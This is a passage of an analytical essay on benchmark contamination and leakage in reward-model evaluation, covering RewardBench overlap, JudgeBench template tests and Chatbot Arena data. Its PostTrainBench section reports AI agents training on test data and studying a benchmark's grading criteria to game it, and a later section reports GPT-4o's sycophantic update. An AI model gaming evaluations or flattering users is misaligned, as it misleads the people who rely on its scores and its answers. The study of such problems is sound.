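2. It splits every prompt into words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and one-letter words.
3. It counts every run of 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 words in each prompt.
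4. It gives each pair of a test prompt t and a training prompt s a score, Σ c_t(g) × c_s(g), where c_t(g) and c_s(g) are the number of times run g occurs in each, and the sum covers all runs.
5. It treats any score above zero as a match, and saves the best match for each test prompt.
6. It starts again with the next source.

Two prompts that share only one seven-word run score 1. Two that share an unbroken passage of L words score 7L − 63, provided L is at least 13 and the passage has no repeated phrases. The three example matches in the note score 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to passages of 313, 59 and 51 words. The longest is an elaborate prompt for a version of Twenty Questions about the user's personality, which two people are very unlikely to have written independently.

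However, the published counts make no distinction between a score of 1 and a score of 2,128. Seven words is a low threshold, since "What is the sum of all the" would be enough to link two unrelated mathematics problems.

The script also saves matches separately for each source, so a test prompt that matches something in both Magpie Ultra and HelpSteer2, another of Skywork's sources, counts twice. The 673 matches therefore involve at most 673 different test prompts.

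### Where the 673 matches are

| Part of RewardBench | Test prompts | Matches | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Programming, six languages | 984 | 297 | 30% |
| Refusals of dangerous or offensive requests | 200 | 63 | 32% |
| Other safety prompts | 540 | 2 | 0.4% |
| AlpacaEval chat prompts | 290 | 32 | 11% |
| MT-Bench chat prompts | 105 | 10 | 10% |
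| LLMBar trick questions | 419 | 36 | 9% |
| All | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

The programming matches probably include many repeats, because the test uses the same 164 problems in six languages. Each language has between 44 and 53 matches, so around fifty problem descriptions, each counted six times, could account for nearly all of them.

Liu and colleagues counted 5,402 matching prompts on the training side. They removed the ones in Magpie Ultra and released the remaining data as version 0.2, which still had 445. Removing those 4,957 prompts reduced the matches on the test side by only 213, from 673 to 460, or one match for about every 23 prompts removed. In the other sources, the ratio was about one to one. Common wording is a more likely explanation for most of the 4,957 than two dozen copies of each test question, although a model used to write prompts can also generate repeats.

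So version 0.2 is only partly clean. Liu and colleagues say the remaining overlap is scattered, hard to detect and probably harmless. The maintainers released a stricter version with the matches from every source removed, and added a leaderboard warning to models they knew had trained on the original data.

### Skywork's scores before and after cleaning

| Model and training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
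|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Both models improved in Reasoning and Safety after Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping comparisons. If the overlap had been inflating the scores, removing it should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning, which had most of the matches. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed comparisons expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench, though they saw nothing unusual when they read the prompts. They got nearly the same results when they removed every matching pair from every source.

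This is decent evidence against a large effect. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because removing 5,000 comparisons also changes what the model learns about everything else. Suppose a fifth of the test prompts overlap with the training data. The original model gets 96% of those right and 92% of the others, and the retrained model gets 93% of both. The overall score has gone up, from 92.8% to 93.0%. But if M is accuracy on the matched prompts and U is accuracy on the unmatched ones, the overlap was worth

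(M_before − M_after) − (U_before − U_after) = (96 − 93) − (92 − 93) = 4 points

on the matched prompts, assuming that both kinds of prompt would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two kinds. Since natolambert published the list of overlapping prompts, the calculation would be easy to do.

A score near 93 on this test also has a standard error of roughly half a point, as large as the changes themselves, although testing both versions on the same prompts removes some of this noise. The retraining differed in one other way. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set to decide when to stop it, whereas they describe the original training as two full passes through the data.

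Comparisons between datasets don't suggest a strong effect either. Preference 700K, an older and larger collection, has 800 matches with RewardBench, more than Skywork's data has. The same two base models scored 86.9 and 88.1 after training on it. The datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison shows only that overlap isn't enough to get a high score.

The 63 refusal matches matter more for claims about safety than the overall figures suggest. Suppose the overlap let a model get all 63 right when it would otherwise have guessed. The gain of about 31 correct answers would add 1.1 points to the overall score, 4.3 to the Safety score, and nearly 16 to the score on the 200 refusal prompts alone. Someone who cites the refusal score as evidence that a reward model discourages dangerous answers should check the refusal prompts in particular for overlap.

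### The HelpSteer2-Preference check

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had already submitted *HelpSteer2-Preference* when RewardBench's maintainers told them that 42 of their 10,000 prompts (0.42%) overlapped with the benchmark. Their prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public, and they suspect that some of RewardBench's sources drew on similar conversations.

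Wang and colleagues repeated the training without the 42 prompts, and the overall score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Chat fell from 98.0 to 97.5 and Chat Hard from 85.7 to 85.3, a net loss of two prompts in each. Reasoning fell by 0.6 points, and Safety did not change. They conclude that the overlap had minimal impact, and differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

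They point out that a seven-word match overstates real overlap, because two prompts can share a template but differ in content. Their example begins "I want you to act as a novelist", the same opening as the Skywork match with 59 words in common. Even a very long match may therefore be a template with a new request at the end.

Chance could also have raised these scores, through a kind of leakage that a search for copied prompts cannot detect. For each setting, Wang and colleagues tested four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the highest result. They also used RewardBench to choose the weights for a model that rated five qualities of an answer. For each weight, they tried every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes over four million combinations.

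### Can a reward model memorise a prompt with new answers?

Wang and colleagues also argue that the shared prompts could not have helped the reward model much. Different models wrote the training answers and the test answers, so the reward model "cannot 'memorize' the reward of a response".

A reward model can benefit from having seen a prompt in training even when the test answers are new. Suppose the solution to a mathematics problem is 42. In training, the preferred answer arrives at 42 and the rejected one at 36. The test has two new answers to the same problem, and the good one also arrives at 42. A reward model that has learned to associate this problem with 42 can pick the good answer without the skill the test should measure, which is following the reasoning.

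Refusals are even easier, because the right choice is the same whatever the wording. When Liu and colleagues built comparisons from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, they always marked refusal as the better response to a harmful prompt. RewardBench does the same in its two refusal subsets. If a harmful prompt appears in both, a reward model can learn to score a refusal higher for that particular prompt, and will pass the test even if it would score a dangerous answer higher for a similar prompt.

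The argument works best for open-ended requests. A training preference between two stories about a lighthouse is little help in judging which of two new ones is better, beyond general preferences about style. So the same number of overlapping prompts could affect scores a great deal on a mathematics test and hardly at all on a creative writing test.

It doesn't carry over to policies, though, because a policy writes its own answers. If its training included good answers to the test questions, the policy can learn their content and repeat it in other words.

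### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

The UltraFeedback dataset took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024), which uses this part of the dataset for training, reports that it has 817 questions and 3,268 answers, each scored by GPT-4. The dataset therefore contained the entire benchmark, with four graded answers to every question.

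The dataset's own contamination check missed the TruthfulQA prompts. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports a search for 13-word runs from three other test sets, which led to the removal of 48 samples, and advises users to check the data against their own tests. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) did so for *Camels in a Changing Climate*, the paper on the Tülu 2 models, and found the TruthfulQA prompts. They left TruthfulQA results out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback.

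Seven months later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the truthfulness of one model, Tülu 2 13B, after training on various preference datasets. The score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. The main comparison used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
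| None | – | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 |
| UltraFeedback without those prompts | 60,908 | 69.3 |
| StackExchange answers | 500,000 | 67.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 |

Training on UltraFeedback without the test questions still raised the score by 12.7 points, a large improvement. Training on the test questions alone did not raise the score.

That second result is only weakly reassuring, because 811 comparisons may be too few to change a model much. A more informative experiment would compare models trained on the full dataset with and without the TruthfulQA prompts, but this one did not. A model trained on the original UltraFeedback may have become more truthful, as the clean version's results suggest, but its TruthfulQA score could still be too high by an unknown amount.

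Newer datasets appear to be cleaner. *SmolTulu* (2024) checks the preference data for the later Tülu 3 models against 17 benchmarks and reports an overlap of 0.61% with TruthfulQA (5 of 817 questions) and 1.24% with AlpacaEval (10 of 805). The highest overlap was 2.72%, with a test of factual knowledge.

### What word matching misses

A search for runs of n words cannot find a question with fewer than n words, even if the training data contain an exact copy. "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" has nine words, so the 7-word search can find it but a 13-word search like UltraFeedback's cannot. Many factual questions are too short for such a search. Lowering n would catch more of them but would also produce many more accidental matches.

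The search misses paraphrases at any length. "If someone swallows the seeds of a watermelon, what is the result?" means the same as the original question but shares no seven-word run with it. The search also misses translations.

Reordering the choices can hide a copied multiple-choice question from the search. For example, "Which planet is largest?" with the choices Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Saturn has eight words, not counting the letters that label the choices, so an exact copy would match. If the training data list the choices in the opposite order, the longest shared run is the four words of the question, and the search finds nothing. A long enough question would still match, because reordering the choices doesn't change its wording.

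Other methods can fill some of these gaps:

- **Comparing meanings.** A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then looks up the nearest training prompts for each test prompt. This can catch paraphrases and translations, but it also returns many prompts that are merely on the same subject, so a person or a second model has to read the candidates.
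- **Standardising the format.** Sorting the choices alphabetically before the search defeats reordering. For programming tasks, one can run the training solution on the test's inputs, since a renamed copy will still produce the right outputs.
- **Tracing sources.** A list of the datasets behind a collection would have revealed TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback without any search.

All of these need access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

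Using the same judge for training and evaluation may have raised scores more than overlapping prompts did, and a search for copied prompts can't detect it. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork's 27B model on the Chat Hard section. Skywork's model led by at most 2.2 points on subsets where people had determined the right answers, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences, since its training data included comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways and some of the subsets have fewer than 50 prompts. But the gap is far larger than any change in score that either team found after removing overlapping prompts.

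### A public "train" set that contained the test

A dataset's label can be misleading too. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one GPU to train small language models for a particular benchmark. The agents could use any data they found online except the test data. One benchmark, BFCL, tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. Its public download has a subset named "train" that contains the evaluation data.

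GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the agents, trained on it in its BFCL runs for three of the four small models. The agent had stated elsewhere that it should avoid test data, so it may well have trusted the label, as a human developer in a hurry could.

Other cases were harder to excuse. An AI judge read the agents' code and data and flagged 23 cases of contamination, spread over five agents. The methods differ in how easily a text search would detect them:

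| What the agent did | Would word matching find it? |
|---|---|
| Loaded the test set and trained on it | Yes |
| Copied test problems and renamed the functions | Probably, if the descriptions stayed the same |
| Used another dataset with problems derived from the test | Only if the wording survived |
| Studied the test's questions or grading criteria and wrote new examples to match | No |

The last method is the hardest to detect with text searches, because the training data need not contain any test questions. Kimi K2.5, for example, read the evaluation files of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, to find its themes and criteria, and then wrote training data to suit them. A developer who studies a safety benchmark's categories and writes preference comparisons for each one is doing something similar, perhaps with good intentions.

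Almost all of the agents' training used imitation rather than preference comparisons. The AI judge can also flag runs wrongly or miss runs it should flag. The results don't show how much the test data raised scores, because Rank and colleagues replaced every flagged run's score with the untrained model's score.

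## How can template leakage be found when the training data are closed?

People without access to a model's training data can still look for leakage by editing the test. If they remove wording that doesn't affect which answer is better, and the model's accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on that wording.

Benchmarks contain plenty of such wording, because their makers often add the same instruction to every prompt so that a program can find the final answer. Suppose the training data include thousands of comparisons with one such instruction, and the preferred answers to them tend to be short. A reward model can learn to prefer short answers whenever the instruction appears. It will then do well on a test with the same instruction and the same tendency, but lose that advantage with a customer who asks the same questions in their own words. As a formula,

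r(x, y) = Q(x, y) + t(x) × H(x, y)

where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, Q is the model's estimate of the answer's quality, and H is whatever else it has learned to reward under the template. t is 1 if the prompt contains the template and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the template removes H. If Q stays the same, the fall in accuracy is what the template had added to the test score.

A model that has memorised the test questions may recall the right answers with or without the template. A steady score therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of leakage.

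### Five letters in JudgeBench

Zhilin Wang, a researcher at NVIDIA, looked for template leakage in Skywork's reward models in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a blog post from July 2025. Skywork had just released a second generation of models without their training data. The best of them beat every earlier reward model on all seven benchmarks it was tested on, and raised the record on RM-Bench from 86% to 96%. Wang thought this was implausibly high for a small model that scores an answer in a single step.

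The task in JudgeBench, another of the seven, is to pick the correct one of two answers to a hard question. Its knowledge section has 154 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. JudgeBench ends each prompt with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers. Each answer still gave its chosen letter once, so the deletions didn't change which answer was correct.

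The table converts Wang's percentages into numbers of items. All five models have eight billion parameters.

| Model | Right with the template | Right without it | Items lost | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama, 40M | 124 (80.5%) | 103 (66.9%) | 21 | −13.6 |
| V2 Llama | 115 (74.7%) | 108 (70.1%) | 7 | −4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 | 107 (69.5%) | 98 (63.6%) | 9 | −5.9 |
| First generation, v0.1 | about 90 (58.5%) | about 82 (53.0%) | about 8 | −5.5 |
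| First generation, v0.2 | 92 (59.7%) | 83 (53.9%) | 9 | −5.8 |

The counts for v0.1 are approximate because its percentages don't match any whole number of items. The two V2 Llama models have the same base model and share 26 million training comparisons, but the 40M model was also trained on others. It got nine more items right than the other model with the template and five fewer without it. Wang concludes that the 40M model is substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other four, and that it "possibly (but not definitively)" had benchmark data in its training set.

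Wang has an interest in the outcome, since NVIDIA's reward models compete with Skywork's. Two months later, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented a new NVIDIA model as first on the JudgeBench leaderboard with 81.4%, below the 82% Wang had measured for Skywork's 40M model. But the Skywork models and JudgeBench are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment.

### How certain is the difference?

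The loss of 21 items is a net figure. If b items went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the net loss is b − c, and its standard error is roughly

√[b + c − (b − c)²/154]

The standard error is about 4 items if no item went from wrong to right, and about 6 if 31 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 40M model's drop. The other drops are less certain individually, but every model did worse.

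Wang's argument depends mainly on the difference between the two V2 Llama models, which is 14 items, or 9 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is about 5 items if no item went from wrong to right for either model, and about 8 if ten items did for each. The difference is therefore between 1.7 and 2.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Publishing the result for each item would settle which standard error is right.

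Small differences in how people run the benchmark also affect the scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the three V2 models on the same 154 items, and they differ from Wang's by one to three items.

The 40M model also started with a larger advantage over guessing. Guessing scores 50%, so its original advantage was 30.5 points, and it lost 45% of that. The other V2 Llama model lost 19% of its advantage and the Qwen3 model lost 30%. The two first-generation models lost 60% or more, although their original advantage was only about 15 items. On this measure the 40M model still looks worse than the other V2 Llama model, but it is no longer the outlier among the five.

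### Innocent explanations

Reward models are often sensitive to changes in a test that should not affect which answer is better. *reWordBench* (2025) made such changes to RewardBench items and found that top models got substantially worse, in many cases falling below chance. The drops of 5 or 6 points in Wang's other models may only reflect this sensitivity. The same could be true of the 40M model if its additional training made it less robust in general. This is plausible because the additional comparisons came from a pool that Skywork had first discarded, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may include noisy preferences.

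The five letters may also have been useful evidence. A string such as KKKKK makes the final answer easy to find, whereas a single letter may be in the middle of a long explanation. If only one of the two answers followed the instruction, a good reward model should have taken that into account. The deletion would then have changed Q as well as H.

Finally, the model may have learned the format from a source other than JudgeBench. People copy instructions from one public dataset to another, and a developer who trained on one of them might not know that a benchmark used the same wording. The score would still overstate how well the model performs for ordinary users, who don't ask for KKKKK, but the overlap wouldn't be evidence of cheating.

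Further edits could separate these explanations:

- Delete an equally long but irrelevant passage from other benchmarks. If the 40M model again loses three times as much as its relative, it is fragile in general.
- Delete the instruction but leave the five letters in the answers, then do the reverse. This would separate the effect of the prompt from the loss of a clearly marked answer.
- Attach the instruction to new questions. If the 40M model does better with the instruction than without it even there, it has learned a habit that goes with the template. If it benefits only on JudgeBench's own questions, memorised items are more likely.

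### What Skywork has disclosed

Liu and colleagues took their data from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the 40 million comparisons contain prompts or answers written by language models. People checked fewer than 500,000, and AI judges and reward models filtered the rest. This left 26 million, which Skywork used to train most of its V2 models. The 40M model, which Liu and colleagues call experimental, was also trained on discarded comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

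They removed test data by dropping every comparison that shared 13 consecutive words with a prompt from any of the benchmarks. The core of JudgeBench's instruction is a 15-word sentence, so this filter should have caught exact copies of it, which is evidence against the simplest version of Wang's suspicion. They later searched both prompts and answers for matches of 5 to 13 consecutive words, used an AI judge to dismiss those that were only common phrases, and found no real contamination among the rest.

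That last step could have missed a template. Liu and colleagues classed about 23% of the matches from their original 13-word search as false alarms. A reviewer might dismiss an instruction as a common phrase if it appears in both datasets but with different questions. It is unknown whether this happened with JudgeBench's instruction.

Other developers deliberately leave templates in their data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* removes a training prompt only if it seems to copy a specific test item, and ignores similarities between templates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that deletes each dataset's standard wording before comparing prompts with benchmarks. Both choices make sense for finding copied questions, because otherwise every prompt in a popular format would match. But if such a search finds no matches, that isn't evidence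 that the training and test templates differ.

Skywork does not seem to have published a reply to Wang. Its paper doesn't discuss the template test, although a version revised after July 2025 answers another of Wang's complaints, that Skywork had not used its reward models to train a policy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks after training with the Llama reward model built from 26 million comparisons, and 34.4 after training with the best first-generation Skywork reward model. The 26-million-comparison model also matched people's choices on 81.2% of an internal set of comparisons, while GPT-4o matched them on 74.3%. Neither result is for the 40M model. If Skywork's annotators, a team of fewer than 20, labelled both the internal set and the training data, the 81.2% could be inflated.

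Wang also argued that the choice of base model might matter, and reported that a Llama model beat a Qwen3 model trained on the same comparisons by 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. According to Skywork's tables, those are the gaps between Qwen3 and the 40M model, which had extra data. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large for two models of the same size, but a gap between base models can have many causes besides leakage.

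### New prompts from real users

Researchers can also test a closed model with prompts that were not public when its developers collected their data. Malik and colleagues did this for RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with how well reward models work in practice, for training policies and for picking the best of several answers.

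RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, only about a month before Skywork's second generation of models. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier model scored 82.1% on it, the V2 Llama model 84.1% and the 40M model 86.5%. Copied prompts can't easily explain these scores if most of the prompts were unpublished until June. The 40M model also kept its lead over the V2 Llama model, which suggests that the extra training data taught it something besides JudgeBench's format.

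New prompts can still have a lot in common with training data. Many WildChat conversations are public, and developers train on them, so the unreleased conversations probably resemble the training data in subject and phrasing. The benchmark's protection is also temporary, because Malik and colleagues have now released the prompts and a model trained later may have seen them.

### Choosing the comparisons on which models disagree

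Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built a test that changes with the models under examination. It uses comparisons on which two reward models disagree most, because comparisons on which they agree provide no information about which is better. The method has four steps:

1. Take prompts from six public benchmarks, and have a language model rewrite them into more varied and difficult ones. For each of 1,000 prompts, collect answers from five models drawn from a pool of 20.
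2. Have ten reward models score every answer, and rescale each one's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
3. For each pair of reward models, A and B, choose the ten comparisons with the largest value of |[s_A(1) − s_A(2)] − [s_B(1) − s_B(2)]|, where s_A(1) is A's rescaled score for the first answer. The 45 pairs of reward models give 450 comparisons.
4. Have Claude Sonnet 4 pick the better answer. A reward model wins if it made the same choice and its opponent didn't. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the wins into a ranking.

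One comparison concerned what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explained that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, but one was longer and gave more of the myth's history. Skywork's V2 Llama model scored the short answer 0.907 and the long one 0.319, a difference of 0.588. ArmoRM, an older reward model, scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a difference of −0.149. The discrepancy between the two models is therefore 0.737. Claude preferred the long answer, so the comparison counted in ArmoRM's favor.

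The resulting ranking differed greatly from RewardBench 2's. Skywork's V2 Llama model came last of the ten and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its comparisons. The other two V2 models in the test came seventh and ninth. Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model came first, with 91.6% agreement, although its RewardBench 2 score of 75.8% was more than eight points below the V2 Llama model's. The test did not include the 40M model.

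Luo and colleagues repeated the competition five times with different prompts and answers, and the ranking hardly changed. They also had two other AI judges and three language researchers assess 200 of the comparisons. The AI judges agreed with the majority of the researchers 92.5% to 94.5% of the time, so bias peculiar to one judge doesn't explain the result.

### Is a new ranking evidence of leakage?

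Luo and colleagues suggest that static benchmarks may overestimate the V2 Llama model's robustness. The new ranking is consistent with leakage, but it would also change if the competition measured something different from the benchmarks, and there are good reasons to think it does.

The competition picks extreme cases. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of ordinary comparisons but strongly undervalues long answers on 1% of them. In a pool of 10,000 comparisons, it would make 100 severe errors, enough to fill its 90 places. Its agreement rate could then be close to zero even though it is usually right. A rate of 24.9% is a warning about the model's worst errors, which a policy trained against it might learn to exploit, but it does not measure the model's ordinary accuracy.

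Style probably matters too. In most of the five cases that Luo and colleagues describe, both answers are sound, and Claude picks the more detailed or better formatted one. In RM-Bench's hard section, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The V2 Llama model scored 86.5% on that section, and a slightly later version of the competition's winner scored 42.1%. A reward model that ignores length and formatting would do well on RM-Bench and badly in the competition, even without leakage in either.

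The ranking doesn't follow known contamination either. The top-ranked model is one of the two that Skywork trained on data later found to overlap with RewardBench. That would be surprising if leakage were the main reason models ranked low, although overlap with one benchmark needn't harm a model elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues rewrite public prompts, so they could run a better test by scoring the same reward models on the original and rewritten versions, using answers from the same language models for both. If a reward model had learned the original prompts, its score should drop more than the others' when the wording changes. Rewriting also makes the prompts harder, but that should affect every model, so the comparison between models would still be useful.

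### Public and private tests

Wang blames the problem partly on how the field rewards openness. Most benchmarks publish their prompts along with the preferred and rejected answers, so a developer can train on them. Others may notice if the developer also publishes its training data, but they probably won't if it publishes only the model's weights. Wang compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Honest developers who publish everything might likewise give up if they keep losing to developers whose scores nobody can check.

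Skywork's history supports the claim about incentives. Its first-generation models received a leaderboard warning about overlap with RewardBench only because Skywork had published their training data. A developer with the same overlap in a private dataset would have received no warning. There is less evidence that open developers have stopped releasing their data. NVIDIA was still releasing its reward-model data in September 2025, when Wang and colleagues published their full recipe.

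Wang proposes that leaderboards immediately start labeling each model to show whether its training data are public, only its weights are, or neither. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to prove misconduct. In the longer term, Wang proposes keeping some test data secret, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards, or training the same policy with each reward model and comparing the results. Wang considers the second option very expensive.

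A secret test prevents developers from training on its items, but outsiders can't check it for wrong labels. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, running the test sends its questions to that developer. A developer who can submit many versions can choose to report only the luckiest one.

Keeping test data unpublished doesn't remove every link between it and the training data. PrincipleBench tests whether reward models can apply a stated criterion such as clarity. Wang and colleagues built it with unpublished human labels from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project. They had never trained on these labels, but their training data came from the same project. An NVIDIA model might therefore benefit from familiar instructions and kinds of prompts, even though no test item had leaked.

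Wang's template experiment would also have been impossible on a secret test, because it required reading and editing the prompts. A compromise is to split a new set of items at random, publish one half and keep the other private. If a later model scores 85% on the public half and 80% on the private half, publication is the likely reason for the gap. With 1,000 items in each half, the gap would have a standard error of 1.7 points. With 154 in each, the standard error would be 4.3 points, too large to detect a five-point gap reliably. A template used in both halves would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged, so the organisers would also have to run the private half with the template removed.

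## What does user approval show when the same users shaped the model?

Users can shape a model by writing prompts that developers later train on and by giving feedback on answers, for example with a vote or a thumbs-up. Splitting the data by user handles shared prompts fairly well, but shared feedback is harder to handle.

### Splitting prompts by customer

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split customers' prompts by user, so that nobody's prompts were in both training and test. They had first removed near-duplicates, meaning prompts that shared a long opening passage, as when someone pastes twenty articles under the same long instruction. They also limited each user ID to 200 prompts, which kept heavy users from dominating the data.

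The test set had 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers, an average of 1.81 each, so the win rate didn't depend on a few people's projects. The reward model's validation set was less varied, with about 28 prompts from each of roughly 500 customers.

The paper's main text says that prompts were grouped by user ID, but its appendix says that the limit of roughly 200 prompts and the split were both by organisation. These are equivalent only if every organisation has a single user. If five colleagues at a travel company were building a booking assistant and all used the same instructions, a split by user could put four of them in training and one in the test, so the model would be tested on a product it had already been trained on. The five could also contribute 1,000 prompts instead of 200. According to the appendix, the split was meant to ensure that the validation set had different use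 cases from the training set, and only a split by organisation does that reliably. Even that wouldn't separate two strangers who both started from the same example prompt in a tutorial.

### Training on prompts from a voting site

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking. Companies with models on the site receive the prompts sent to those models, so they can train on requests from the same users who will judge their next model.

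In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations, they found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, so a company with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test. Some of the repeated prompts are probably popular riddles, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry".

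To see how much this could help, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data from the site. The rest came from a private mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and programming data. They then tested the models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from the site's users, using GPT-4o to judge the models' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, an unrelated multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

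| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is highly specific to the site.

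I think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. MMLU is an exam, and practice at open-ended conversation needn't improve exam results, whoever the practice came from. The model with no Arena data may have had too little practice at conversation. A better control would have used the same judge on open-ended prompts from people who don't use the site. If the win rate had doubled there too, that would mean the Arena data had taught the model to converse better in general. Some of the gain could also be preference leakage if the Arena data included answers from OpenAI's models, since the judge, GPT-4o, belongs to the same family.

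### The site's reply

Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, correctly replied that the 112% figure isn't about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. On the site's own rating scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 205 points, but nobody has shown that human voters would raise the 70% model's rating by close to that much.

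Arena-Hard is the site's own test, and its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the rankings from human votes, so Singh and colleagues had reason to use it as a stand-in. But the correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it could break down for a model trained on Arena data. Entering the three models on the site and letting people vote would settle whether it does. The site has an interest in the result, and so do several of Singh's co-authors, who work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

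The two sides also disagree about private testing. Some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4. Arena answers that the resulting bias is small (about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes) and disappears as new users vote.

A version's measured score combines its real standing with voters and luck. With 3,000 votes, luck has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If all 50 versions were equally good, luck would make the winner's score about 14 points too high on average. If the versions really differed, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would lead the average version by about 47 points, of which only about 4 would be luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, but Arena is right that most of the lead in the second case would be a real improvement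 and that fresh votes remove the part due to luck.

However, the improvement is real for people who vote on Chatbot Arena. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they come from the same sort of users, so they can't show that a company has picked the version that suits those users best. According to Singh and colleagues, the site's users lean towards developers, and its length limit keeps out long documents. This is a leakage problem for a hospital that uses the ranking to judge what its staff would prefer, but not for a company that wants to top the ranking.

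Reward models can have the same problem. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, built a test called PPE from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes. A reward model trained on other votes from the site is tested against the preferences of the same crowd it learned from. PPE also has 2,555 prompts whose answers are verifiably right or wrong, so a developer can check whether a reward model that improves on the votes also improves on these prompts.

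### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published that week, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives details of the training and testing.

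The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

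Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users. These tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive signals from users.

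So thumbs ratings were both a new part of the training and part of the test. Neither post reports how much approval rose, or how much of the rise came from flattery.

### Leakage or a poor measure?

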